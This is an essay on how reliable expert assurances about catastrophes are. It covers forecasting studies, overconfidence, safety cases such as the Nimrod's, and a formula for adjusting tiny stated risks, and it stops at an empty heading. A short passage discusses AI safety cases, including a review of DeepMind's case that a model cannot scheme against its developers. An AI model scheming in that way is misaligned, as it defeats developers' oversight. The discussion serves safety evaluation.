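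In *Profiles of the Future* (1962), the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke proposed that a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and that one who calls something impossible is very probably wrong. His examples included scientists who had dismissed aircraft and space travel. People remember those dismissals because engineers later built the machines. Hardly anyone collects the correct dismissals, such as those of a great many perpetual-motion machines. Isaac Asimov later qualified Clarke's law, adding that if the public enthusiastically takes up an idea that the elderly scientists reject, the scientists are probably right.

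Clarke's law also applies much less well to accidents than to inventions. People who called flight impossible were likely to be proved wrong because engineers spent decades trying to make aircraft fly, whereas hardly anyone tries to make a reactor melt down.

Other selection effects make assurances look more reliable than they are. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak for 13 years, and some laboratory infections never come to light. Experts also tend to give public assurances about things that already worry people, which are probably more dangerous than the average technology.

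To avoid these problems, a researcher would have to list assurances before knowing how they turned out, then follow every one, but no general register of assurances exists. Psychologists who test political forecasts have a similar problem. The textbook solution is to sample at random from all the questions that matter, but, as Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues write in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, "no one knows how even to define that universe". A researcher could more feasibly follow a narrower set, such as every safety report that one regulator received in one year. Nuclear power comes closest to a complete record, since every licensed reactor had some such assessment and the number of meltdowns is roughly known.

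Even in a perfect sample, many assurances would be useless for measuring how often experts are wrong, because they give no probability. *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, criticizes the huge press coverage of H5N1 bird flu for never giving the probability of a pandemic, which readers needed to judge the health officials afterwards.

### Tetlock's 284 experts

Studies that record every forecast in advance provide the total needed to calculate an error rate. The most famous is by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who collected predictions from 284 experts on politics and economics over almost 20 years. According to a review of his later book *Superforecasting*, they made 82,361 predictions.

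According to *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of the project, Tetlock usually offered experts three possible outcomes, for example that a government would lose ground, hold its position or gain strength at the next election. The expert rated each outcome's likelihood from 0 to 10, and the three ratings had to add up to 10. Tetlock treated a rating of 1 as a 10 percent chance, and so on up the scale. He then checked how well calibrated the experts were and how well they distinguished what happened from what did not, which is called discrimination.

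*The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019) reports that about 15 percent of the outcomes experts called impossible or nearly impossible happened anyway, and more than a quarter of those they called sure things did not. The experts were barely more accurate than someone who gave every outcome a one-in-three chance, although they beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates. They were no more accurate in their own specialities than outside them.

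The coarse scale makes the 15 percent figure less damning. An expert who thought an outcome had a 3 percent chance had to choose either 0 or 10 percent, so a rating of 0 might mean anything up to about 5 percent. If the "impossible" group contained only ratings of 0, the outcomes in it happened at least three times as often as they should have. That is serious overconfidence, but few of these experts were claiming that an outcome had only a one-in-a-million chance.

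The denials were still evidence, though much weaker than the experts believed. Exactly one of three outcomes happens each time, so an outcome picked at random would happen 33 percent of the time. The outcomes that experts dismissed happened 15 percent of the time. A dismissal therefore cut the odds of an outcome from 1:2 to about 1:6.

Tetlock has complained that reviewers eager to expose false expertise often exaggerated how badly the experts in his study did. The study did not show that they forecast no better than a chimpanzee throwing darts, though many people remember it that way. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Phil Tetlock on predicting catastrophes, why keep your politics secret*, he called it a "somewhat dangerous misreading" to use his book to justify ignoring expert opinion on the consequences of Brexit.

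### Forecasts that took 25 years to check

Tetlock also asked smaller groups about rarer events. In 1988 and 1997 he had forecasters estimate the chance that each of about 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. In 1997 he added questions about borders and breakaway regions. The answers were known by 2022. The table counts every forecast except those of exactly 50 percent.

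| Forecasters and topic | How often the event happened overall | How often it happened when they thought it unlikely (below 50%) |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists on nuclear proliferation | 8.0% (69 of 858) | 2.3% (18 of 792) |
| Other forecasters on nuclear proliferation | 6.2% (111 of 1,794) | 3.8% (65 of 1,711) |
| Specialists on borders | 13.3% (152 of 1,140) | 9.0% (96 of 1,066) |
| Other forecasters on borders | 13.6% (324 of 2,389) | 9.6% (214 of 2,238) |

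Countries that proliferation specialists thought unlikely to go nuclear did so at less than a third of the overall rate. Border specialists' doubts that a border would change were much less informative, about on par with anyone else's. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that proliferation is easier to forecast because it depends partly on nuclear engineering, which rests on firmer principles than theories about why borders move.

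These samples are small despite the thousands of forecasts. There were 15 proliferation specialists and 9 border specialists, and only three countries (India, Pakistan and North Korea) became declared nuclear powers. A forecast below 50 percent is also a much weaker statement than an assurance, although 65 percent of all the answers were exactly zero.

Forecasters erred towards alarm as well as reassurance. On average, they overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons and underestimated changes to borders. The proliferation specialists were wrong in 15 of the 66 cases where they thought a country likely to go nuclear, a much higher error rate than for their denials.

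### What people mean by certain

Experts who deny a catastrophe often claim far more certainty than Tetlock's scale allowed. In 1977 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how well people use extreme odds. In one experiment, they asked volunteers to say which of two causes of death was more common in the United States, and then to give the odds that their answer was right. Scott Plous describes the results in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

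| Odds the volunteers gave | Errors if they were well calibrated | Actual errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 to 1 | 1% | 27% |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 0.01% down to 0.0001% | 10 to 15% |

The psychologists found that, beyond a certain point, the volunteers' accuracy had very little to do with how long their odds were. The volunteers were sincere enough to be willing to stake money on those odds. But they were ordinary people answering general-knowledge questions, and experts might do better.

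Physicists make the same kind of mistake, even in careful published work. Max Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared the stated margins of error in past measurements of physical constants with later, more precise results. They counted a new result as a surprise if it fell more than 2.3 standard deviations from the old one, which should happen about 2 percent of the time if errors follow the bell curve. They found that physicists had consistently understated their errors. In 1941, for example, the recommended speed of light was 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The modern value, 299,792, differs from it by four times that margin.

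In 1974 engineers had a rare chance to check a prediction within days. A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology piled soil on an embankment north of Boston until it gave way. Seven leading experts predicted how much soil this would take, and each gave a range that he thought had an even chance of containing the answer. Christian (2007), in *The reliability of the geotechnical enterprise*, recounts the results, which Hynes and Vanmarcke published in 1976. The embankment failed after 18.7 feet of extra fill. The experts' average guess of 15.6 feet was respectable, but none of their seven ranges included the right answer. If the ranges had been accurate and independent, the chance of seven misses would have been

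(1/2)<sup>7</sup> = 1/128

The experts were all assessing the same embankment, so their errors were probably linked, which makes the result less surprising than it would be if the errors were independent. But when the experts also gave a minimum and a maximum, only three of the seven ranges included the answer, 18.7 feet. Members of the audience did better with much less preparation, and 16 of their 26 even-chance ranges included the answer. Christian does not know why. Perhaps people who felt less expert gave wider ranges.

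The embankment was stronger than the experts' average guess, so their overconfidence did not make them too reassuring. Experts can be overconfident about danger as easily as about safety, and general studies of overconfidence cannot show which error is more common among people who assess catastrophes.

The largest recent study, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman 2025), surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials whose job is to judge threats. They came from more than 40 countries and were asked mostly about current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time, and statements they gave a 90 percent chance were true only 57 percent of the time. About 68 percent of the officials would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to everything.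 Like Tetlock's experts, they were wrong more often when confident that something was true than when confident that it was false.

These were quick answers to a survey, and considered judgments can be much better. Friedman cites a study of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, who were underconfident. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips found in *Calibration of Probabilities* that weather forecasters were well calibrated, unlike most other groups. Plous reports the same of expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers. All of these people learn quickly and repeatedly whether they were right, whereas someone who estimates the chance of a meltdown almost never does.

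Selection can distort these experiments too. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and his colleagues argued that researchers create much of the apparent overconfidence by choosing unusually tricky questions, and that it can disappear or reverse under other conditions. This is a good objection to general-knowledge quizzes, but it has less force against the measurements of physical constants, because nobody selected constants such as the speed of light for being tricky.

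### From elections to catastrophes

The failure rate of denials depends heavily on how common the denied events are, so the 15 percent rate doesn't carry over to assurances about catastrophes. If it did, dozens of the world's several hundred working reactors would have melted down. On Tetlock's three-way questions, a dismissal reduced the odds of an outcome from 1/2 to 0.15/0.85, or about 0.18, which divides them by about 2.8. If a dismissal is equally informative about rarer events, it divides their odds by the same factor.

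| Chance of the event before an expert dismisses it | Chance after the dismissal |
|---|---|
| 1 in 3 | 15% |
| 1 in 100 | About 1 in 280 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 1 in 28,000 |

Experts with the same skill would therefore be wrong about once in 7 dismissals of a political outcome and once in 28,000 dismissals of a rare disaster. They could still be badly overconfident about the disaster. If they had put its chance at one in a million, their estimate would be about 35 times too low, even though almost all their assurances would prove correct.

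Nobody knows whether a dismissal is equally informative in both fields. Someone with a good physical theory can rule things out more firmly than a political analyst can, and one recession forecast described earlier was nearly worthless as an assurance. Tetlock's experts were also research subjects with little reason to reassure anyone, whereas a company's engineers may have to defend their product.

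The starting chance is also often unknown. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues note that many of the risks that matter most are unique and have no reference class, perhaps because they have never happened. Nuclear war is a similar case, since no one has used a nuclear weapon in combat since 1945. In 1997 Tetlock's proliferation specialists put the chance that someone would do so within 25 years at 11 percent on average, compared with 18 percent for the other forecasters. No one did, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored worse, and people would now cite them as experts who had played down the danger.

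That comparison depends on a single run of history. Tetlock and colleagues admit that nobody can tell whether the risk of nuclear war in those years was 5 percent a year or a billion times smaller. Even at 5 percent a year, the chance of 25 years without one is

0.95<sup>25</sup> ≈ 28%

so a quarter of a century of peace is only modest evidence that the risk was lower.

### The failure nobody could record

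The record is even less informative about human extinction, because any civilisation that survives to check it will find that extinction has never followed an expert's denial, however reckless the denial was. Imagine 1,000 inhabited planets where scientists each run an experiment that experts have called safe but that has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone on the planet. About 900 planets survive, and historians on all of them write that the experts were right. If the chance were 90 percent, only about 100 planets would survive, and their historians would write the same thing.

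People who were alive before the experiment could have died in it, so their survival may be some evidence that it was safe, though philosophers disagree about this. The dispute hardly matters for a single experiment with a 10 percent risk, because survival would be 90 percent likely if the danger was real and 100 percent likely if it was not, a likelihood ratio of only 1.1. It matters much more for a long run of risks. If the danger was real, the chance of surviving 50 such experiments would be about 0.5 percent, so anyone who ignores the selection effect will treat survival as strong evidence of safety, with a likelihood ratio of about 200.

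Smaller disasters leave survivors to count them, so they mostly avoid the problem of survivorship bias. Evidence about an extinction risk can avoid it too, if it comes from places where a disaster would have spared the observers. CERN's argument from very dense stars is an example, because a black hole could destroy a distant star without harming the astronomers watching it.

An estimate of how often expert assurances fail should therefore exclude those about extinction. Nobody would survive to record such a failure, so including these assurances would make experts look more reliable than they are.

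## What separates assurances that held from those that failed?

Nobody knows how often expert assurances about catastrophes fail, but readers can check whether a particular assurance resembles the ones that failed. The table scores nine assurances on five features. Failures "share a cause" if one event could defeat several safeguards, or ruin several investments, at once.

| Assurance | Outcome | Was the mechanism well understood? | Had nature or long use run the test? | Could failures share a cause? | Did the assessor gain by reassuring? | Did dissent get a hearing? |
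|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bomb will not ignite the air | Held | Yes | No | Does not apply | Partly | Yes |
| Colliders will not destroy the Earth | Held so far | Partly | Mostly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Farmers will prevent mass famine in the 1970s | Held | Partly | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Waiting for proof about CFCs is safe | Failed | No | No | Does not apply | Yes | Partly |
| AIG's swaps will not lose a dollar | Failed | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
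| The shuttle will fail once in 100,000 flights | Failed | Partly | Yes, with bad results | Yes | Yes | No |
| British beef is safe | Failed | No | No | Does not apply | Yes | Partly |
| L'Aquila is in no danger | Failed | No | Partly | Does not apply | Yes | No |
| A large tsunami at Fukushima is too unlikely to matter | Failed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The table leaves out claims that remain unresolved, such as the early statements about the origin of COVID-19. It also leaves out the Soviet story about Sverdlovsk, which was a lie. The calculation about igniting the air was secret, so it is an assurance only in a loose sense.

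Self-interest is too common to separate the assurances that held from those that failed. The assessor had something to gain in all six failures, but so did the physicists who worked for the collider laboratories, and so do most people whom a company or government asks for reassurance.

Whether the experts understood the mechanism separates the two groups a little better. Among the assurances that failed, only the Fukushima one came from experts who knew how the disaster could happen. Benedict (2014) reports in *The myth of absolute safety* that in 2008 the plant's owner, TEPCO, discussed its own simulations of waves up to 52 feet high. Higher sea walls would have taken about four years to build and cost several billion yen. TEPCO could afford them but didn't build them. One manager had said that local people might start asking questions if the company spoiled the scenery for the sake of safety.

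None of the six failed assurances had passed a severe test beforehand. Earlier rockets had in effect tested the shuttle managers' figure and contradicted it. Among the assurances that held, those about colliders had support from cosmic rays, which had already produced collisions like those in most of the experiments. Nothing had tested whether a bomb could ignite the air, but the physicists understood the process well enough to calculate a worst case. A sound assurance seems to need either a worst case that someone can calculate or a real test at least as severe as the new danger. The famine forecast doesn't fit this pattern well, since nobody in 1968 could have shown that harvests would keep up.

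Dissent got a full hearing in two of the three cases that held and in none of the six that failed. Luck could easily produce such a pattern. If a feature has nothing to do with the outcome and appears in two of nine cases, the chance that both are among the three that held is

(3/9) × (2/8) = 1/12

With five independent features like this, the chance that at least one would do as well is 1 − (11/12)<sup>5</sup>, or about 35 percent. The scores are also judgements made with knowledge of the outcomes, and investigators search much harder for ignored warnings after a disaster than after a success. Nine hand-picked cases can suggest which questions to ask, but not how much weight to give each answer.

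### Accidents that nobody foresees

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will produce accidents nobody foresees, however careful their operators are. These systems have two properties, complex interaction and tight coupling. *Sources of technology failure* (2023) illustrates complex interaction with a loop in which A affects B, C and D, B and D affect A, and a change in C makes D behave unexpectedly. Operators can't trace the cause of a fault in such a system in time. Tight coupling means that each step follows the last so quickly that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it.

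In *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Collins quotes Perrow's example of a fire on an airliner over Iowa. Chafing had worn the insulation off a bundle of wires. Fuses would normally have dealt with the short circuit, but the wires happened to run behind a coffee maker, which few analysts would have listed as a threat to the aircraft.

If Perrow is right, no list of accident sequences for such a system is complete, and the probability that analysts calculate by adding up the list will usually be too low. But his theory gives no estimate of how often the unforeseen accidents happen. It is also hard to refute, because its defenders can explain any long safe record by saying that the system was less tightly coupled than it looked.

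In testimony on offshore drilling (published as the MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk management in the oil and gas industry*), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), said that accidents are "not inevitable" and pointed to airlines, American nuclear power and the US Navy. Before 1963 the Navy lost a submarine about every two to three years. After the *Thresher* sank that year, it set up a strict safety programme called SUBSAFE. Leveson said it had lost none in the 48 years since. In fact the *Scorpion* sank in 1968, but the Navy had not certified that submarine under SUBSAFE. At the old rate the Navy would have lost 16 to 24 submarines over those 48 years, so luck cannot explain the improvement.

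Researchers at Berkeley reached similar conclusions from studying aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where they found constant training, overlapping checks and rewards for admitting mistakes. They had chosen organisations with good records, so they could not tell how many others had the same habits and failed anyway. Carrier crews and controllers also repeat the same tasks thousands of times and learn from small errors, but an organisation cannot learn that way if its first serious error is a catastrophe.

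### Accepting the warning signs

Diane Vaughan's account of the Challenger launch explains how experts can get used to a danger they see repeatedly, without anyone having to lie or break a rule. She called this the normalization of deviance. Engineers find damage that the design did not allow for, study it and decide that it is tolerable. After the shuttle flies again and returns safely, they treat that damage as normal, so they compare any slightly worse damage with the last flight instead of the original design.

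The weakness of Vaughan's theory is that it relies on hindsight. A machine as complicated as the shuttle produces many oddities, most of them harmless, and a team that stopped for every one would never fly. The theory is little help in identifying the dangerous ones beforehand. A team could at least write down before a flight how much damage it would accept, so that any later change to the limit would be visible.

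The sociologist Lee Clarke studied plans for disasters that no organisation knows how to handle, such as plans to evacuate whole cities before a nuclear war. He called them "fantasy documents" because they serve mainly to persuade people that somebody is in control. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer, 2017) cites an article by Clarke and Perrow on American evacuation procedures for nuclear accidents. These procedures cover small leaks but not catastrophic failures. According to Benedict, nuclear operators in Japan believed that even holding accident drills would reveal to the public that nuclear power was not absolutely safe.

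Some plans are realistic, and writing a plan can expose gaps. One useful check is whether anyone has rehearsed the plan for a large accident.

### How airliners became reliable

Downer examines a puzzle about aircraft reliability. American regulators require each critical system on an airliner to average a billion hours between failures. Testing a single copy for that long would take about 114,000 years, so engineers test parts for shorter periods and calculate how rarely a part and its backup would fail together.

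Airliners have turned out to be about as reliable as the calculations predicted, even though the method has the same weaknesses for airliners as for reactors. One event can disable both a part and its backup, as when a flock of birds hits two engines at once, and every test differs from real use in ways that may matter.

Downer's explanation is that regulators really rely on the record of earlier aircraft, not on the calculations. A new airliner closely resembles older ones that have flown for millions of hours, so its makers and regulators can mostly assume that it will perform as those did. Manufacturers change designs slowly, and they put electronic flight controls and composite materials in passenger jets only after air forces had used them for decades. They also investigate each crash closely. After two Comet airliners were lost in the 1950s, investigators found that stress had built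 up at the corners of the rectangular windows, a problem that pressure tests had not revealed.

A slightly unrealistic test can ruin a claim that something fails only once in a billion hours, though it hardly affects a claim that something works 99 percent of the time. Other scholars had argued that flaws in tests rarely matter in practice. The historian Edward Constant, for example, observed in 1999 that "most of our stuff works most of the time". Downer accepts this for ordinary engineering, but not for claims of such extreme reliability.

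Downer's main comparison is Concorde, which broke with the standard design. Only 14 Concordes entered service, and they made about 50,000 flights with one fatal crash, in 2000. Downer concludes from this that Concorde was about ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. One crash is too few to establish that, because it is consistent with a true crash rate anywhere from about 1 in 9,000 flights to 1 in 2 million.

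The Boeing 737 MAX is evidence that small changes matter. It was a revision of an airliner that had flown since the 1960s, but Boeing added software that could push the nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. A good service record is evidence only about the parts and uses of a design that have stayed the same.

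Reactors have neither advantage. About 400, of many designs, were running in 2011, and builders adapt even similar plants to their sites. Downer concludes that the success of airliners is no reason to trust reactor safety calculations. This seems right for the smallest calculated accident probabilities, though reactor engineers also learn from accidents.

### The Nimrod

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use. Britain introduced them for nuclear plants in 1965 and made them compulsory for military aircraft in 2002. They ought to correct several of the faults above, because the author has to list the dangers and explain why each is under control.

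On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod, a Royal Air Force patrol aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. In his summary, reproduced in *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, he blames design changes that manufacturers made in about 1969, 1979 and 1989.

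The Nimrod's safety case, finished the year before the fire, should have caught the problem. It took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, did most of the analysis but left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the fire hazard from the hot pipe. BAE deliberately did not tell its customer how much was unfinished. The Ministry of Defence team then rated the fire hazard "tolerable", and QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE's reports.

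Haddon-Cave traced this to a general belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. The people writing the safety case therefore treated it as paperwork. Inferring safety from a long flying record works for airliners, but the Nimrod had changed several times over those years, and its crews were flying it harder as it aged. There had also been warnings. A hot-air duct had burst on another Nimrod in 2004, and crews had seen fuel leaks since the 1970s.

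*Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers (Haddon-Cave, 2017), described the result as "paper safety". Few of the people who flew and maintained the Nimrod knew that the safety case existed. Haddon-Cave wanted shorter documents, written with their help and renamed "risk cases", so that authors would stop assuming safety. He still called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. British military aviation kept them, and the Military Aviation Authority's *MASSC Issue 3* now presents the Nimrod's failings as a warning.

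### Do safety cases work?

In the slides *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, Leveson argues that someone can always make a case for a system's safety, even if the system is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest, a tendency called confirmation bias. She wants engineers to look for ways the system could cause harm and design them out from the start. In a 2014 email discussion, *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she added that SUBSAFE does not use safety cases and that some American companies favoured them to avoid stricter rules.

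Her paper *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) made the bolder claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Peter Wilkinson, a former regulator who had helped develop the British offshore system, responded in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He found no source for the claim and said that North Sea data did not support it. But the data he cited began in the late 1990s, several years after the system did, so they cannot show whether safety cases helped.

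Wilkinson argued more convincingly that the Navy can write detailed rules because it runs a few classes of similar submarines, whereas oil platforms differ greatly and belong to many companies. Fixed rules also rest on an unstated argument that anyone who follows them will be safe, and *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* notes that a flaw in such an argument can go unrecognised. Wilkinson agreed that confirmation bias is a danger, and his remedy was a strong regulator who challenges every case. No one played this role for the Nimrod, whose adviser did not read the reports.

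Few people have measured whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases*, call the evidence for their value poor, although all three work in the field. They reject some criticisms, such as that engineers write safety cases only at the end of a project, but they take confirmation bias seriously. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, reports research suggesting that it may be impossible to write a safety case without this bias. Quantifying confidence in the argument does not yet solve the problem, because *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* found little evidence that any method of doing so is trustworthy.

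### Safety cases for AI

Since 2024, AI companies and government researchers have begun to adapt safety cases to advanced AI models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that most of this work uses the term "safety case" without following the method. The usual argument is that a finished model is safe to release because tests found nothing dangerous. By contrast, an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and the final tests are only one check on those decisions. Feakins and colleagues warn that AI safety cases could become another form of paper safety.

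They also criticise a proposal that regulators should read each safety case alongside a "risk case", which argues that the model is dangerous. They write that the Ministry of Defence considered risk cases and rejected them. Their objection is weaker than it sounds, because requiring somebody to argue the other side directly addresses confirmation bias.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes how outside reviewers built counter-arguments to test a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that a model was incapable of scheming, or secretly working against its developers. The reviewers found that the document did not make clear which decisions it was meant to support and included little about the company's own safety procedures. They also found that tests of behaviour on particular tasks were not enough to show that the model lacked a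 dangerous ability altogether. They judged the safety case by the standards for a decision to release a model, which are stricter than those for a research exercise.

This gap is the problem Downer raises about tests. AI developers have less evidence to fill it than aircraft makers do, because they replace their models too quickly to build up decades of service. Feakins and colleagues propose adding evidence from every stage of a model's development and use. That is a sensible way to find more faults, but it is unproven, since even the older industries have little evidence that their safety cases prevent accidents.

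## How far should a stated tiny probability be raised?

Someone who cannot check a safety case or a risk calculation still has to decide how far to believe it. *Probing the Improbable*, by Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg of Oxford University, proposes a way to do this. An expert's calculated probability of a catastrophe assumes that the calculation is sound. The reader therefore has to add the probability that the calculation is unsound and the catastrophe happens.

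### The formula

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

- P(X) is the probability of the catastrophe, which is what the reader wants to know.
- P(A) is the probability that the expert's argument is sound, and P(not A) is the probability that it is flawed. Together they make 1.
- P(X|A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is the figure printed in the expert's report.
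- P(X|not A) is the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is flawed.

Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so the reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening. The total is

(10<sup>−9</sup> × 0.999) + (10<sup>−3</sup> × 10<sup>−3</sup>) ≈ 1.001 × 10<sup>−6</sup>

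or just over one in a million, about 1,000 times the printed figure. If the catastrophe then happened, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. A claim that something is impossible sets P(X|A) to zero, but the second half of the sum remains.

*Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* (Alexander, 2010) makes the same distinction between the confidence that follows from a model and the lower confidence people should have once they allow for mistakes in it.

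### The hardest number to know

Almost all of that answer came from P(X|not A) and P(not A), the two numbers the reader had to guess. The next table keeps the 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw and changes only P(X|not A).

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Total chance of catastrophe | Times the printed figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1,000 |
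| 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million | 2 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 1 billion | 1 |

So the printed figure may need almost no correction or an enormous one. A sensible starting point for P(X|not A) is the probability the reader would have given the catastrophe without the argument. A flaw in a safety argument removes a reason for confidence, but it isn't usually a reason to expect disaster. For example, the safety case for the Brookhaven collider had several faults, but the physicists who corrected one of them still found a tiny risk. For laboratory-made flu viruses, past accidents give a rough idea of the risk without the disputed calculation, but there is no such record for a disaster that has never happened.

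Ord and his co-authors also used the formula to work out how low the risk from CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC) had to be. If people would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, and 6.5 billion were alive, then P(X|not A) × P(not A) had to be below about 1.5 × 10<sup>−7</sup>. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X|not A), had to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it "overly bold" to assume so low a figure without a substantial argument. A physicist could reply that nobody had given good grounds for a higher figure either, so the disagreement is mostly about which side has to supply the evidence.

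### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), *Probing the Improbable* divides an argument into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, if the theory is) × P(calculation correct)

A theory is the general science behind the argument. In the 19th century Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its true age. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which produces additional heat. A model applies a theory to one case. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb had the right theory but left a reaction out of their model. Calculation covers everything from arithmetic to software. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

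Estimating the chance of a flaw separately for the theory, the model and the calculation helps a reviewer decide what to check. If those chances are 1 in 10,000 for the theory, 1 in 100 for the model and 1 in 1,000 for the calculation, the argument has about a 1.1 percent chance of being flawed, nearly all of it from the model. Repeating the calculation would lower that chance by at most about 0.1 percentage points.

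Long arguments have more places to go wrong. One of the Brookhaven safety papers needed about 30 steps to reach its conclusion. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 percent, far above the risk calculated in the paper. The chance of an error large enough to overturn the conclusion is lower, because many errors are harmless. About 11 percent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* contained errors, and most of these were in rounding or copying.

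### What retractions can tell us

Ord and his co-authors based their rough figure for P(not A) on how often journals retract published papers. About 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers had been retracted, but a statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treated the retraction rate as a minimum, since many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

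The raw retraction rate has risen since. *Characteristics of retracted research papers before and during the COVID-19 pandemic* counts 14,717 retractions among 24.5 million papers from 1999 to 2022, or 6 in 10,000. That is about ten times the older figure, but scientists aren't necessarily making ten times as many mistakes. The rate depends both on how often researchers publish flawed work and on how well others catch it, as *Inconsistent and incomplete retraction of published research* points out. According to *A Comprehensive Survey of Retracted Articles from the Scholarly Literature*, retractions were about 400 times as common in anaesthesiology as in history, relative to the size of each literature. Differences in how careful researchers are seem unlikely to explain the whole gap.

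Many retractions also have nothing to do with whether the conclusion was true. Of 114 papers retracted from Korean medical journals, 66 had been published twice and only 5 contained a scientific error, according to *Characteristics of Retractions from Korean Medical Journals in the KoreaMed Database*. CERN could add that its safety report was checked much more closely than an average medical paper. A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is a reasonable guess for a careful argument, but nobody has measured the actual rate.

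### How a second argument helps

A separate argument for the same conclusion can greatly reduce the problem. Suppose two arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed. If they fail independently, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. If the chance of catastrophe when both are flawed is again 1 in 1,000, the total risk is only about 2 in a billion. But if one in ten of the flaws in the first argument would also invalidate the second, the total risk is about 100 in a billion.

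Shared sources are easy to miss. The 2008 argument that the LHC could not make dangerous black holes relied partly on eight white dwarf stars. *The Black Hole Case* notes that the only observations cited for five of them came from a single paper. *Probing the Improbable* therefore recommends asking other people to repeat the work, and having one team assess the risk while another tries to show that it is real.

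### Objections

Doubt about the argument behind a tiny stated probability should raise it, because the probability has far more room to rise than to fall. A risk of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, but it can rise a millionfold. For the same reason, doubt about the argument should lower a probability that is extremely close to 1. When the stated risk is moderate, the errors may roughly cancel out, since mistakes can also make a danger look larger, as they did in the gloomy forecast for the Apollo missions.

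The method also seems to have no end, since whoever checks an argument may be wrong too. Ord and his co-authors applied this to themselves. If there were a 90 percent chance that their own method was mistaken and readers should take the printed figure at face value, the estimate in their example would be

(0.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup>) + (0.1 × 10<sup>−6</sup>) ≈ 10<sup>−7</sup>

which is still about 100 times the printed figure. In practice people can stop checking when the remaining risk is small compared with what is at stake. A one in a million chance of a billion deaths amounts to 1,000 expected deaths and deserves more work. The same chance of a house fire does not.

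A bigger worry is that the method could make any imagined danger look serious. For example, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. *Probing the Improbable* answers that *not* dropping it seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the two risks cancel out. This argument works for the pencil, but not when somebody has invented a mechanism for the danger.

Germany's constitutional court, the Bundesverfassungsgericht (2010), faced this question when a woman asked it to make the government act against the LHC. The judges accepted that the greater the possible harm, the lower the probability at which the state must act, and that a disaster of "apocalyptic" size must be practically ruled out. But they required a coherent warning. General mistrust of physics was not enough, and the size of the feared disaster did not excuse the gaps in her account. They reasoned that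 otherwise anyone could stop any research project by making up a warning to suit it.

This filter is sensible because it requires some reason to think that P(X|not A) is more than negligible. But it does not protect against a pathway that the analysis omitted. In 1980, for example, nobody could have given that court a coherent account of how reactions on polar clouds lead to ozone loss.

### Johnson's questions for judges

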